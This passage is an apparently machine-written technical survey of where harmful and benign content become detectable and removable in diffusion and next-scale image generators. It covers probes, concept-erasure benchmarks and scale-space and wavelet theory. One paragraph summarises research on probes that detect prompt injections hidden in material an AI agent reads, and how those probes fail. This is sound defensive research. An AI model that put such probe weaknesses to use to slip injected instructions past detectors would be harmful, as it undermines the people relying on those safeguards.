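# Where harmful and benign content separate inside coarse-to-fine generative models

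## What coarse, fine and separable mean in a generative model

Generative models are neural networks that produce new images, text or other data resembling the examples they learned from. Many image generators work from coarse to fine, producing the rough layout first and the detail later. Language models mostly write word by word, but their internal processing has a comparable progression. Early stages stay close to the individual words, and later stages represent more abstract properties of the text. Both kinds of model can produce harmful content, such as gore, pornography, racist pictures or help with a crime. Developers would like to catch this content before the model finishes it, and ideally remove it without changing anything else. They therefore need to know at which stage a detector can tell harmful content from benign content, and at which stage the harmful part can be removed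 cleanly, since these may not be the same stage.

Much depends on what the difference consists of. Three pairs of images cover a good part of the range:

- A bloody battlefield against a bicycle. The whole scene differs: colours, layout, number of figures. A badly blurred thumbnail would be enough to tell which is which.
- A real gun against a toy gun in the same hand. Person, pose and room all match, and the difference comes down to a detail such as an orange tip on the barrel.
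- A hateful against a neutral arrangement of the same people and objects. A crowd, a man and a rope can make up a rescue or a lynching. No single object gives the difference away, because what differs is a relation: who does what to whom.

It would be strange if one stage of generation were the right place to look for all three.

### How the models work

A diffusion model learns to undo noise. Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, give the standard recipe. Training starts from a clean image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\eta$, so that at step $t$ the mixture is

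$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\eta$$

As $t$ grows, $\bar\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 to nearly 0, so $x_t$ changes from the picture itself to pure static. A network learns to reverse one small step of this process. To generate a new image, the model starts from static at the last step (step 1000 in their experiments) and removes a little noise at a time until a clean image remains. In a text-to-image model, the network also receives the user's prompt at every step.

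The timestep $t$ increases from the clean image toward noise, so generation begins at the *largest* $t$. "Early" means early in generation, when the noise is high.

A diffusion model works on a full-size sample from the first step to the last. In Stable Diffusion, the open model behind much of this research, the sample is a compressed code of the image, which also stays the same size throughout. In the early steps, it is still uncertain which picture the static will turn into.

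*ScaleErasure* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how a next-scale model first predicts a 1×1 grid, which is one token (a discrete code) for the entire picture, then a 2×2 grid, then a series of finer ones. Each grid depends on all the coarser grids before it. Each early token covers a large area of the picture, so it may encode a naked breast together with the beach behind it. This mixing is the main reason to expect problems when editing at coarse scales.

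Next-scale models and language models both consist mainly of transformer layers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and sends the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step moves information between positions, so that the vector for "bank" can include information from "river" a few words earlier, and a second step processes each vector separately. The layer adds the results to the vectors and passes them to the next layer. Researchers call the vectors between layers *activations*, and most of the detection work described below consists of training small classifiers on them.

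### Four meanings of "level"

People who say that a model handles content at a high or low "level of abstraction" may mean any of four things.

| Meaning | What it measures | One end | Other end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scale | Spatial resolution | Few large cells (coarse) | Many small cells (fine) |
| Noise level | Noise left in a partly generated sample | Nearly pure static (early) | Nearly clean (late) |
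| Depth | Position of a layer, counted from the input | Next to the input | Next to the output |
| Concept granularity | Breadth of a category | "Harmful" | "A handgun pointed at a face" |

Coarse scale, high noise, deep layers and broad concepts are four different things. They sometimes occur together, but they don't have to.

When Sclocchi and colleagues added noise to photographs and then removed it, they found that past a certain amount of noise the subject changed while small features could survive. In one case, a dog's paws and ears turned up on a jaguar. Earlier work on diffusion had reported the more intuitive result, that heavy noise wipes out fine detail but spares the overall picture. Sclocchi and colleagues used depth in an image classifier as a proxy for how high-level a feature is. This is sensible, though not a direct measure, because deeper layers tend to respond to more complex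 features.

In a next-scale model, an activation's depth in the network does not determine its scale. Every grid, including the 1×1 grid, passes through every layer, so an activation in the last layer can still belong to the coarsest description of the image.

Breadth of concept corresponds least well to scale. "Harmful" is a very broad category that covers one member of each of the three pairs above, but for the guns, changing a few pixels changes whether the label applies. "Bicycle" is a much narrower category, and a bicycle is recognizable in a thumbnail. Anyone who argues that broad concepts must be settled at coarse scales is confusing two rows of the table.

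### Three meanings of "separable"

"Separable" is just as slippery. In its statistical sense it concerns the data alone. Let $P$ be the distribution of harmful samples at some stage and $Q$ the distribution of benign ones. Their total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that the two assign to the same event:

$$D_{TV}(P,Q) = \sup_A |P(A) - Q(A)|$$

Total variation distance, $D_{TV}$, runs from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). If harmful and benign samples are equally common, the best possible classifier has an error rate of $\frac12 - \frac12 D_{TV}$, a result that *Mimic and Classify* (2018) lists as folklore. At a distance of 0.8, that classifier is wrong 10% of the time, though we may not know how to build it.

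Linear readability is how well a single weighted sum of the activations can tell harmful inputs from benign ones. It can rise from layer to layer even as separability in the other sense, total variation distance, falls. A layer that computes a fixed function of its input can only preserve or lose information, so it never increases the total variation distance between harmful and benign inputs. Linear readability often does increase, because the layers rearrange the information into a form that a weighted sum can pick up. So if a study finds that harmful prompts "separate" at layer 15, the information was almost certainly present earlier, in a form that was harder to read linearly.

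Another sense of "separable" is selective editability, which concerns intervention. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets two requirements for it. For prompts that ask for the target, the edited model must produce none of the images that the original would have produced. For all other prompts, it must stay within the original's range, or in practice close enough by some similarity measure. *Six-CD* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2024) adds that the model must keep the innocent part of a prompt that includes the target, as well as its abilities on innocent prompts. When one method removed Iron Man from a night scene in which he watches fireworks by a lake, it also removed the fireworks. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) makes a similar distinction for language models between complete interventions, which leave no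 trace of the target, and selective ones, which spare everything correlated with it.

Being able to detect a concept in a representation does not guarantee that it can be removed. *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) gives a small example of why. A representation has two numbers per person, one for gender and one for profession, and gender can be read perfectly from its own number. But a classifier that maximizes the margin between the genders will also use profession if profession lines up with gender in the borderline cases.

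Suppose, as a made-up example, that two women are at (1, 1) and (3, −1) and two men are at (−1, −1) and (−3, 1), where the first number represents gender and the second profession. The first number alone separates the women from the men with a margin of 1. The sum of both numbers separates them with a margin of √2, so the widest-margin classifier uses the sum. An edit meant to remove only gender then projects all four points onto the line where the sum is zero. The points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) both land on (0, 0), which erases their professions as well as their genders. The other two land on (2, −2) and (−2, 2), where the first number still distinguishes the woman from the man.

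A more careful editor could have set the first number to zero and done no harm. A coarse token may not leave that option. Suppose one token stores 0 for a clothed person on a beach, 1 for a clothed person in a street, and 2 for a naked person in either place. Any value above 1.5 signals nudity, without error. But whoever wants to replace the 2 must choose between 0 and 1, and the token no longer holds the background that would settle the choice. (The prompt might still supply it.)

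*Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) gives conditions under which a clean swap is possible. It represents the input as the value of the concept and a code for everything else. If that code is statistically independent of the concept, and the two together reconstruct the input exactly, then (under one further mild assumption) changing the value changes only the concept. Real data rarely meet these conditions. For example, battlefields come with smoke and mud, so a code that records the smoke also contains a good deal of information about the violence.

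### What a probe shows

Researchers usually measure linear readability with a linear probe. They collect activations $h$ from some layer, label each one harmful or benign, and fit weights $w$ and an offset $b$ so that the score $w \cdot h + b$ is high for one group and low for the other. Fitting the probe does not change the model.

Studies generally report the result as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful example scores above a randomly chosen benign one. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect ranking is 1. AUROC needs no decision threshold, which makes it convenient for comparing layers, but it can overstate how well a probe will work in deployment, where a threshold has to be chosen. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that a threshold set on one dataset did not carry over to another.

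The probe has parameters of its own, so a high score may only mean that it has memorised its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their real task was to label each word with one of 45 part-of-speech tags. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word appeared. Random tags contain no grammar, so a probe can succeed only by memorising words. They defined *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task (a property of probes, unrelated to selective editing).

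A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on the real task and 71.2% on the control, and the difference gives it a selectivity of 26.0. A small neural network used as a probe reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, but the second could have achieved most of its accuracy through memorization. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of two layers in the language model ELMo. The first layer had higher accuracy than the second, 97.2% to 96.6%, but lower selectivity, 26.0 to 31.4. The layer where a probe is most accurate may therefore not be the layer where harm is represented.

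Control tasks suit properties of single words, but it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences (Belinkov, *Probing Classifiers*, 2021), and harmfulness is mostly a property of whole sentences or whole images. Control accuracy reflects the representation as well as the probe, since *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that it drops substantially when a randomly initialised model replaces the trained one. According to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), low selectivity leaves open whether the probe exploited spurious features. A study that reports no control gives the reader even less information for judging the probe's result.

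A probe that passes shows that the information is present, but not that the model *uses* it. In *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020) tested this distinction by training models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentence pairs in the past tense. Tense never varied, so it could not help with the task. A probe for tense still scored 82.2% on their simplest model, compared with 82.4% for the same model trained on ordinary mixed data and 50% for guessing. Much of the tense information came from pretrained word vectors. When the model started with random vectors instead, the probe's score fell to about 60%, still above chance.

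Interventions show the same gap. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) studied failures of language models on medical questions. A probe's confidence about a case did not correlate with the effect of steering (adding a fixed vector to the activations) on that case, and erasing the concept lowered accuracy by 3.6 percentage points. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) used a probe to locate spatial information in BAGEL, a model that handles both images and text, but intervening on one direction or on a larger subspace had no spatially selective effect. The paper attributes this to the information being entangled with the model's general capacity.

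A failed probe also does not prove that an edit at the same stage would fail. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) reports vectors that make most of the tested models name the colour of an object, although no decoder in the study could recover that task from the activations. One probe seemed to succeed on all six models, but the control probe did as well or better.

### Hard negatives

Every result about separation depends on which benign examples the harmful ones are compared with. Telling battlefields from bicycles is an easy test, and a detector can pass it by reacting to the colour red. A hard negative is a benign example that shares the topic, wording or scene of the harmful ones, such as a toy gun, a rescue with a rope or, in text, a question about how to kill a Python process.

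Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, show that an easy test can be badly misleading for probes that look for hostile instructions hidden in the material an AI agent reads. On the standard evaluation, position in the conversation and text length alone, without access to the model, gave an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98. Standard probes flagged 92–98% of harmless texts that merely had the format of an attack. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data, with no other change, cut that to 3–16%. Probes for harmful requests have a milder version of the problem. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* reports false alarms on 29% to 42% of benign prompts that only sound harmful, and *False Sense of Security* (2025) traces such errors to phrasing and trigger words.

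The choice of negatives especially affects claims about when separation happens. With easy negatives, almost any stage that carries topic or colour will seem to carry harm, so separation will appear to happen early. An early-separation result without hard negatives may be correct, but it measures when the topic appears.

### How image studies keep score

Most studies that remove concepts from image generators test the result in the same way, as *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* already did in 2023. They generate images from a set of risky prompts called I2P and count nudity before and after the removal with a detector called NudeNet. They also use FID and CLIP score to check that quality has held up on ordinary prompts. The prompt set, the detector and both metrics have known weaknesses.

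*Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2023) introduced I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a set of 4,703 prompts written by real users and collected from an online archive. The prompts were found by searching with 26 keywords under seven headings (hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images, illegal activity). Only 1.5% contain toxic language, which makes the set useful because a word filter would miss the rest. But the search ranked archived images by their similarity to a keyword, so a prompt may not produce anything objectionable. Ren and colleagues generated several images per prompt and found that most I2P prompts seldom yield the unwanted content, especially nudity. If a prompt yields unwanted content one time in five, 80% of its images are harmless even before anything is erased from the model.

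NudeNet finds body parts in an image and gives each a confidence score. Its developer, notAI-tech, lists 18 labels, including faces and covered body parts, so each study has to choose which labels count as nudity and how confident the detector must be, and these choices differ. *Consistency-Preserving Concept Erasure via Unsafe-Safe Pairing and Directional Fisher-Weighted Adaptation* (2026) counts four labels at a threshold of 0.7. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) counts nine at 0.6, including feet, armpits and bellies, so it can count an image of a person in sandals as nudity when the first study would not. *Example-Based Spatial Guidance for Training-Free Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* (2026) uses a threshold of 0.8 because lower ones produce many false positives.

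Those false positives can greatly inflate nudity counts. For one attack on its own edited model, *VisualErase* (2026) reports that NudeNet flagged 36 of 118 cases, while a stricter procedure that required recognisable anatomy confirmed none. NudeNet had flagged blurred patches, male torsos, suits of armour and puppets. The error also seems to vary with the generator. On the same images from the newer model FLUX.1-dev, *TEA* (2026) reports 67.9% with NudeNet and 11.5% with LlavaGuard, a safety classifier that judges the whole image. Some of that gap may reflect a difference in strictness, but it is too wide to justify comparing leftover nudity across models by NudeNet counts alone.

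NudeNet detects only nudity. For violence or hate, researchers often use Q16, a general classifier of inappropriate images, though Schramowski and colleagues say it tends to flag unobjectionable pictures. Ren and colleagues tabulated eleven removal methods, of which eight had been tried on nudity and three on harmful content more broadly. The gun and rope pairs involve harms other than nudity, which have been studied less.

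FID (Fréchet Inception Distance) compares two *sets* of images. A standard vision network turns each image into a vector of features, and FID measures how much the two sets of vectors differ in mean and spread. A lower score means the sets are more alike. FID does not measure whether any particular picture kept its fireworks. The score also depends on the reference set. Unmodified Stable Diffusion scores 14.43 against real photographs in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, while Wang and colleagues report 2.91 for their edited model and leave the unmodified one blank, presumably because its own images served as the reference. The two scores are therefore not comparable. FID also doesn't match people's preferences very well. As Schramowski and colleagues strengthened their safety method, FID worsened from 14.43 to 18.76, yet about 63% of user judgments still rated the altered images as good as the originals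 or better.

CLIP score measures how well an image matches its prompt. CLIP is a network that maps images and texts into one shared vector space, and the score is the cosine similarity between the two vectors. Researchers normally compute it on wholly benign prompts, where a method that deletes both Iron Man and the fireworks can still score very well. Ren and colleagues therefore propose generating an image from a prompt that contains the unwanted concept, then scoring it against the same prompt with that concept removed. Of the measures described here, this variant comes closest to testing selective editing directly.

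## Scale-space and wavelet theory: what survives coarsening

A viewer can tell a battlefield from a bicycle in a thumbnail, but not a gun from a toy. How much of the difference between two images survives depends on how they are coarsened, and the mathematics of coarsening is much older than generative models. Researchers in Japan wrote down its axioms in 1959, according to *A Unified Theory of Image Scaling* (2026), and Western researchers rediscovered them about two decades later.

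The rediscovery came from computer vision, which had to deal with objects that exist only over a range of scales. Lindeberg (1996), in *Scale-space*, gives the example of a tree branch, a concept that makes sense between a few centimetres and a few metres but not at a nanometre or a kilometre. A program that looks for branches without knowing how far away the tree is cannot choose the right amount of smoothing in advance. The solution was to smooth the picture by every possible amount and study all the results together. This family of smoothed pictures is called the picture's *scale-space*.

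### Blur as heat flow

In *Scale-Space Filtering*, Witkin (1983) smoothed one-dimensional signals, such as the brightness along a row of pixels. He replaced each value with a weighted average of its neighbours, using weights that follow a Gaussian (bell) curve, and gradually widened the curve. At each width he marked the inflection points, where the slope of the smoothed signal is steepest or shallowest. As the blur decreases, new inflection points may appear, but old ones never vanish. Plotted against the amount of blur, with the coarsest scale on top, their positions form arches that are closed above and open below, so one can trace any coarse feature down to the fine scale. Because blur shifts features, Witkin identified them at the coarse scale and located them at the fine scale. He also noticed that the stretches of signal that survived a wide range of blur were usually the ones people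 see at a glance.

Koenderink (1984), in *The Structure of Images*, extended the idea to pictures and asked which kinds of smoothing are legitimate. His main requirement, which he called causality, was that every feature of a blurred picture must have a cause in the sharper one. Suppose a point is the brightest in its neighbourhood. If more blur made it brighter still, the blurred picture would contain a brightness that nothing nearby in the sharper picture accounts for. So at a local maximum the brightness has to fall, and at a local minimum it has to rise. The Laplacian $\nabla^2 L$, which is the sum of the second derivatives of the brightness $L$, is negative at a typical maximum and positive at a typical minimum. The rate of change must therefore have the same sign as the Laplacian. In an unknown picture the maxima and minima could be anywhere, so Koenderink imposed this relation at every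 point. He also required the smoothing to treat all positions and directions alike, which leaves only one equation, up to the choice of units:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial t} = \tfrac12 \nabla^2 L$$

This is the heat equation. Brightness spreads through the picture as heat spreads through a metal plate, so bright spots dim and dark spots brighten. In Lindeberg's units, the solution at "time" $t$ is the original picture blurred with a Gaussian of variance $t$, or standard deviation $\sqrt t$ pixels.

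A Gaussian blur of variance $t_1$ followed by one of variance $t_2$ equals a single blur of variance $t_1+t_2$, which mathematicians call the *semigroup* property. For example, blurs with standard deviations of 3 and 4 pixels combine into one of 5 pixels, because their variances, 9 and 16, add to 25. Anyone with a slightly blurred picture can therefore compute all the blurrier versions without the original.

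The effect is easiest to see on waves. A picture is a sum of sine waves of different frequencies, where a wave of frequency $\omega$ repeats every $2\pi/\omega$ pixels. Differentiating a sine wave twice multiplies it by $-\omega^2$, so the heat equation for its amplitude $A$ becomes $dA/dt = -\tfrac12\omega^2 A$, and the solution is

$$A(t) = A(0)\,e^{-\omega^2 t/2}$$

The cutoff is rather abrupt because the frequency is squared in the exponent. After a blur with a standard deviation of 2 pixels ($t = 4$), a wave that repeats every 64 pixels keeps 98% of its amplitude, one that repeats every 8 pixels keeps 29%, and one that repeats every 4 pixels keeps 0.7%.

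The best-known axiom of scale-space theory is that coarsening must not create new structure. In one dimension, Gaussian blur satisfies it in a strong sense, since the number of local maxima and minima never increases. *Discrete approximations of Gaussian smoothing and Gaussian derivatives* (2023) explains that this requirement, together with the semigroup property and some regularity conditions, makes the Gaussian the only possible smoothing kernel. In two-dimensional images, Gaussian blur can create new maxima, although Koenderink wrote that it could not. Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny (1994), in *Linear scale-space*, describe a counterexample that goes back to Lifshitz and Pizer. If brightness is treated as height, the image has two broad hills, one higher than the other, and a narrow ridge that climbs steadily from the top of the lower hill to the top of the higher one. The lower hilltop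 is not a local maximum, because the ridge continues uphill from it. Blur flattens the narrow ridge much faster than the hills, so a dip eventually forms between them and the lower hilltop becomes a local maximum.

Such events seem to be rare, though they can happen in ordinary images. A weaker rule, which Lindeberg calls non-enhancement of local extrema, holds in any number of dimensions. Blurring never makes an existing maximum brighter or an existing minimum darker. The new peak contains only what one could have computed from the sharper picture, so counting blobs is a poor way to measure information.

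### What blur keeps and what it loses

Blur on its own destroys no information. The factor $e^{-\omega^2 t/2}$ can be tiny but is never zero, so someone who knew the blurred picture exactly could divide by it and recover every wave. Lindeberg and ter Haar Romeny call the smoothing a one-way process that in general cannot be reversed, and in practice they are right. For example, blurring with a standard deviation of 4 pixels reduces the amplitude of stripes that repeat every 4 pixels from 100 grey levels to about 0.0000003. Recovering the stripes means multiplying by roughly 370 million, which magnifies any error in the data by the same factor. If the computer stores brightness in whole grey levels, rounding removes the stripes entirely.

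Blurring usually comes with added noise, rounding (quantisation) or keeping only some of the pixels (subsampling), and these cause the actual loss of information. A practical coarsening involves at least one of them.

The rule that a network layer never increases total variation distance holds for coarsening too. Its general form, for any procedure $T$ that treats harmful samples ($P$) and benign ones ($Q$) alike, is the *data-processing inequality*:

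$$D_{TV}(TP, TQ) \le D_{TV}(P,Q)$$

Any test on the coarse picture can be run on the original by coarsening it first, so the best test on the original is at least as good as the best test on the coarse picture. If $T$ adds random noise, one can add the same kind of noise before testing. When $T$ is an exact blur, it can be inverted, so the two best tests are equally good.

The same argument applies to generation. In a diffusion model, each sample depends only on the previous sample and the prompt. Given the prompt, an early sample therefore contains no information about the finished picture that a later one lacks. So the best possible detector with access to the sample and the prompt never gets worse from one step to the next. If a study finds that detection peaks halfway through generation, the peak must come from the particular detector or its training data.

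However, the information that separates harmful from benign content need not start low. Some samplers are deterministic, so the initial noise determines the whole image. A detector with enough computing power could run the generator to the end and inspect the result. With these samplers, harmful and benign content are therefore fully separable at the first step, although no simple classifier could separate them there.

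Linear readability, however, can increase when a feature loses information. Suppose a feature measures the contrast between a hand-held object and its background. It is +1 for a light gun against a dark wall, −1 for a dark gun against a light wall, and 0 when there is no gun. If light and dark guns are equally common, a linear probe on this feature has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, because half the guns score above the empty hands and half score below. Taking the absolute value removes the distinction between light and dark guns, but every gun now scores 1 and every empty hand scores 0, so the AUROC rises to 1. The total variation distance between the gun and no-gun classes is 1 both with and without the sign.

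This works because dropping a sign is a nonlinear operation. Averaging neighbouring pixels is linear, so any linear probe on the averages is also a linear probe on the pixels, and averaging can never improve the best possible linear probe. It can still improve the probe a researcher fits from limited data. With 200 labelled pictures of 64×64 pixels, a probe has 4,096 weights and can fit almost any assignment of labels. Averaging down to 8×8 leaves 64 values per picture, so the probe is far less able to fit arbitrary labels. Rising probe accuracy at coarse scales may therefore mean only that the researcher had few examples.

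### Averages and details

Gaussian scale-space is redundant because each blurred picture shares much of its information with the next. Wavelets split a signal into pieces that don't repeat one another. Stéphane Mallat published the general theory, called multiresolution, in 1989. Its simplest case, the Haar wavelet, uses only averages and differences.

Four pixels in a row form two pairs, and we can describe each pair by its average and half the difference between its pixels. The average measures the pair's brightness, and the half-difference measures how that brightness is divided between the two pixels. Adding the half-difference to the average recovers one original pixel, and subtracting it recovers the other.

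| Signal | Pair averages | Half-differences |
|---|---|---|
| (6, 2, 3, 3) | (4, 3) | (2, 0) |
| (2, 6, 3, 3) | (4, 3) | (−2, 0) |
| (7, 5, 3, 3) | (6, 3) | (1, 0) |
| (2, 2, 3, 3) | (2, 3) | (0, 0) |

Suppose (6, 2, 3, 3) is harmful and (2, 6, 3, 3) is benign. Their averages are identical, so no detector that sees only the coarse version can do better than chance. They differ only in the sign of one detail coefficient, so it is easy to turn one into the other by flipping that sign, which leaves every average unchanged.

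If (7, 5, 3, 3) is harmful and (2, 2, 3, 3) is benign, their pairwise averages, (6, 3) and (2, 3), are enough to distinguish them. But changing the first average from 6 to 2 without changing the details gives (3, 1, 3, 3), which keeps the harmful signal's difference between the first two values. A generator that produces its details only after the edit, to match the new average, could avoid this. So the coarse scale may be the right place to detect a difference but insufficient for removing it unless the finer scales change too.

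The same split can be repeated on the averages. In a two-dimensional picture, each round produces one grid of averages and three grids of details. A 64×64 picture becomes a 32×32 coarse picture and three 32×32 detail grids, then the coarse picture is split again, until it is a single number. That number and all the detail grids together still contain 4,096 values, and no information is lost unless a detail grid is discarded.

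Guth, De Bortoli and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Score-Based Generative Modeling*, use this to write the probability of an image as a product over scales. If $x_j$ is the coarse picture after $j$ rounds and $\bar x_j$ the details that the $j$-th round splits off, then

$$p(x) = \alpha\; p_J(x_J)\prod_{j=1}^{J} \bar p_j(\bar x_j \mid x_j)$$

where $\alpha$ is a constant that accounts for rescaling. To make an image, one draws the coarsest picture, then details that suit it, then finer details that suit the result.

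The product also lets us identify the scale at which two kinds of picture differ. Kullback–Leibler divergence, another standard measure of the difference between distributions, is the sum of the divergence of the coarsest pictures and, for each scale, the average divergence of the details given the coarser picture. Suppose harmful signals have the detail +2 in 90% of cases and −2 in the rest, benign signals have the reverse, and all the averages agree. The coarse term is then 0, and the detail term is $0.8 \ln 9 \approx 1.76$. Total variation distance doesn't add up in this way, though in this example it also goes from 0 to 0.8 once the detail is included. The divergence terms would be hard to estimate for real images, but they define what it means for harmful and benign images to differ at a given scale.

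### Why noise hides fine detail first

An ordinary diffusion model neither blurs nor averages. It adds *white* noise, which has the same strength at every frequency. The coarse-to-fine order comes from the images, whose slow waves are much stronger than their fast ones. Falck, Pandeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Fourier Space Perspective on Diffusion Models*, express this as a signal-to-noise ratio. If $C_i$ is the variance of the images at frequency $i$, the ratio at step $t$ is

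$$\mathrm{SNR}_t(i) = \frac{\bar\alpha_t\, C_i}{1-\bar\alpha_t}$$

Photographs have spectra that fall roughly as a power of frequency. Take a power of 2, and compare a wave that repeats twice across the picture with one that repeats 20 times. The fast wave has ten times the frequency and so a hundredth of the variance. Set the two variances at 100 and 1:

| Stage of generation | $\bar\alpha_t$ | SNR, 2 cycles | SNR, 20 cycles |
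|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.01 | about 1 | about 0.01 |
| Middle | 0.5 | 100 | 1 |
| Late | 0.9 | 900 | 9 |

Early on, the slow wave is about as strong as the noise, while the fast wave is a hundred times weaker. By the time the fast wave is as strong as the noise, the slow wave has long been clear. Guth and colleagues give the exponent for natural images as 1 instead of the more usual 2. With that exponent, the gap between the two waves would be tenfold instead of a hundredfold, but the slow wave would still appear first.

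This order has drawbacks. *Cloud Diffusion Part 1* (2025) points out that the fine waves get only a short stretch of steps near the end, even though there are far more of them. After one round of the Haar split, three quarters of the values are details. By the time the fine waves form, the coarse waves constrain them heavily. The paper proposes noise with a spectrum like that of the images, so that all frequencies would emerge together, and argues that this should produce better correlations between coarse and fine structure. Part 1 presents theory and motivation, so this advantage is a prediction.

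### Models that build images scale by scale

Some researchers have built the coarse-to-fine order into the model instead of relying on the noise to produce it. Guth and colleagues did so to save time. A standard diffusion model handles strong and weak frequencies together, and the number of steps it needs depends on the ratio of the largest variance to the smallest, which is 100 in the example above. For Gaussian data, Guth and colleagues prove an upper bound on the number of steps that grows with the cube of this ratio, and the ratio grows with image size. Their wavelet model rescales the details at each scale to similar variances, so the bound no longer depends on image size.

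In tests on 128×128 photographs of celebrities' faces, the model generated a 32×32 picture first and then two rounds of Haar details. With 16 steps per scale, its faces looked much cleaner than those of a standard model with 16 steps, and its FID levelled off after at least a hundred times fewer steps. It levelled off at 20, which is rather high. The paper attributes this to the 32×32 starting picture, which still had a wide range of variances and would have needed thousands of steps to come out well. The method also relies on the details being close to Gaussian once the coarser picture is known.

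A wavelet-based generative model finishes a low-resolution picture, such as 32×32, before it generates the details, so a detector could inspect the picture at that stage. Ordinary diffusion has no such stage, since every frequency is present at every step under a different amount of noise. Next-scale models are closer to the wavelet design, though their grids contain learned tokens instead of averages.

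In *Learning multi-scale local conditional probability models of images*, Kadkhodaie, Guth and colleagues (2023) built an image model that used the whole picture only at the coarsest scale, where the picture is small. At finer scales, each detail could depend only on nearby details and nearby coarse values. This was enough for faces, and the neighbourhoods could be much smaller than in a comparable model that worked on pixels. Faces are an easy case because the eyes and mouth are in predictable places, so the result may not extend to crowded scenes. If it does, long-range arrangements, such as who stands where, have to be settled in the coarse picture, because the networks that add detail each use too small an area to coordinate them.

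Rissanen, Heinonen and Solin (2022) based the model in *Generative Modelling with Inverse Heat Dissipation* on the heat equation. It learns to undo blur, with a small amount of noise added at each step. The noise is essential because an exactly blurred image still determines the sharp one, so only one output would be possible. They reported that overall colour and shape could be partly separated in the generated images, which standard diffusion models had not shown. They also used spectral analysis to highlight the implicit frequency order in ordinary diffusion.

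### Objections to the frequency account

The spectral account describes ordinary diffusion well enough, but it is less clear that image generation has to go from coarse to fine. Falck and colleagues tested this with a process called EqualSNR, which gives the noise the same spectrum as the images, so that all frequencies have the same signal-to-noise ratio at any given step. The resulting model generates low and high frequencies together. If the coarse-to-fine order were essential, its images should have been clearly worse than those from ordinary diffusion.

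Overall, EqualSNR did about as well as standard noise. The team compared the two on three sets of photographs under two matched schedules. With 1,000 steps, EqualSNR had the lower FID in four of the six comparisons, but on faces under one of the schedules it did substantially worse, scoring 10.37 against 6.59 for standard noise.

EqualSNR reproduced fine detail better than the standard model. A simple classifier, given only two numbers summarising an image's highest frequencies, could tell the standard model's images from real ones with 62% to 65% accuracy, but its accuracy on EqualSNR images was about 52%, close to guessing. The researchers also trained both models on black pictures with 46 to 50 scattered white pixels, where the fine detail is the whole content. The standard model drew too many dots on average, while EqualSNR drew the right number.

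The tendency of early steps to produce coarse structure therefore depends on both the images and the white noise added to them. Gerdes and colleagues had already argued in 2024 that the choice of noise determines how much the generation of neighbouring frequencies overlaps in time. The overlap could range from none, with a model finishing each frequency before starting the next, to complete, with all frequencies generated at once. A detector designed to identify the layout from early steps may not work on a model that uses different noise, even if the two models produce similar pictures.

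Another objection is that the frequency account wrongly predicts how pictures change. Sclocchi, Favero and colleagues (2024), in *Probing the Latent Hierarchical Structure of Data via Diffusion Models*, repeated their earlier noise-and-denoise experiment and measured the size of the patches that changed together. In random fields with a power-law spectrum and no other structure, these patches keep growing as the noise increases, until nothing of the original is left. In real photographs, they were largest after about 60% to 70% of the noising steps and then shrank, which image spectra alone cannot explain. The peak came where the subject of the picture tends to change, as the group's hierarchical models of data predict.

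### Spatial frequency is not meaning

Sclocchi and colleagues treat frequencies and feature levels as complementary descriptions of an image. Frequencies capture the geometry of pixels, whereas a "high-level" feature may be a face and a "low-level" one an eye. Whether a picture is harmful depends on its meaning, which can be found at any scale or at several.

In a 512×512 picture, the orange tip might cover 4×4 pixels and differ from a black barrel by 100 levels in one colour channel. If the picture is averaged over cells of 16×16 pixels, the tip shifts the value of its cell by about 6 levels, which a sensitive detector might pick up if given the location. With cells of 64×64 pixels, the shift is 0.4 of a level, far below the ordinary variation between photographs, and more serious harm would not make it larger.

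A relation can be harder still to detect, because it may not sit at any single scale. Suppose two pixels have a coarse value, their average, and a fine value, half their difference. Let the average represent how the figures are arranged and the half-difference represent what the rope is doing. The harmful scenes are (7, 5) and (1, 3), and the benign ones are (5, 7) and (3, 1), all equally common. Both groups have averages of 6 and 2, and both have half-differences of +1 and −1, so a detector given only one of the two values does no better than chance. Together, the values separate the scenes perfectly, because harm depends on their combination. For example, a half-difference of +1 is harmful with an average of 6 and harmless with an average of 2. But even with both values, a linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, whatever weights it gives them.

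## Mathematical models of when a generated feature is decided

Spatial frequency is a poor guide to meaning, so a theory of when a model determines the content of an image needs data with built-in levels of meaning. Sclocchi and colleagues used artificial data from the random hierarchy model, which Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in a study of how deep networks learn. This model works like a grammar. A class label such as "snow leopard" expands into parts like a head and paws. The head expands into ears, eyes and a mouth, and so on down to the smallest details, which are all a viewer sees.

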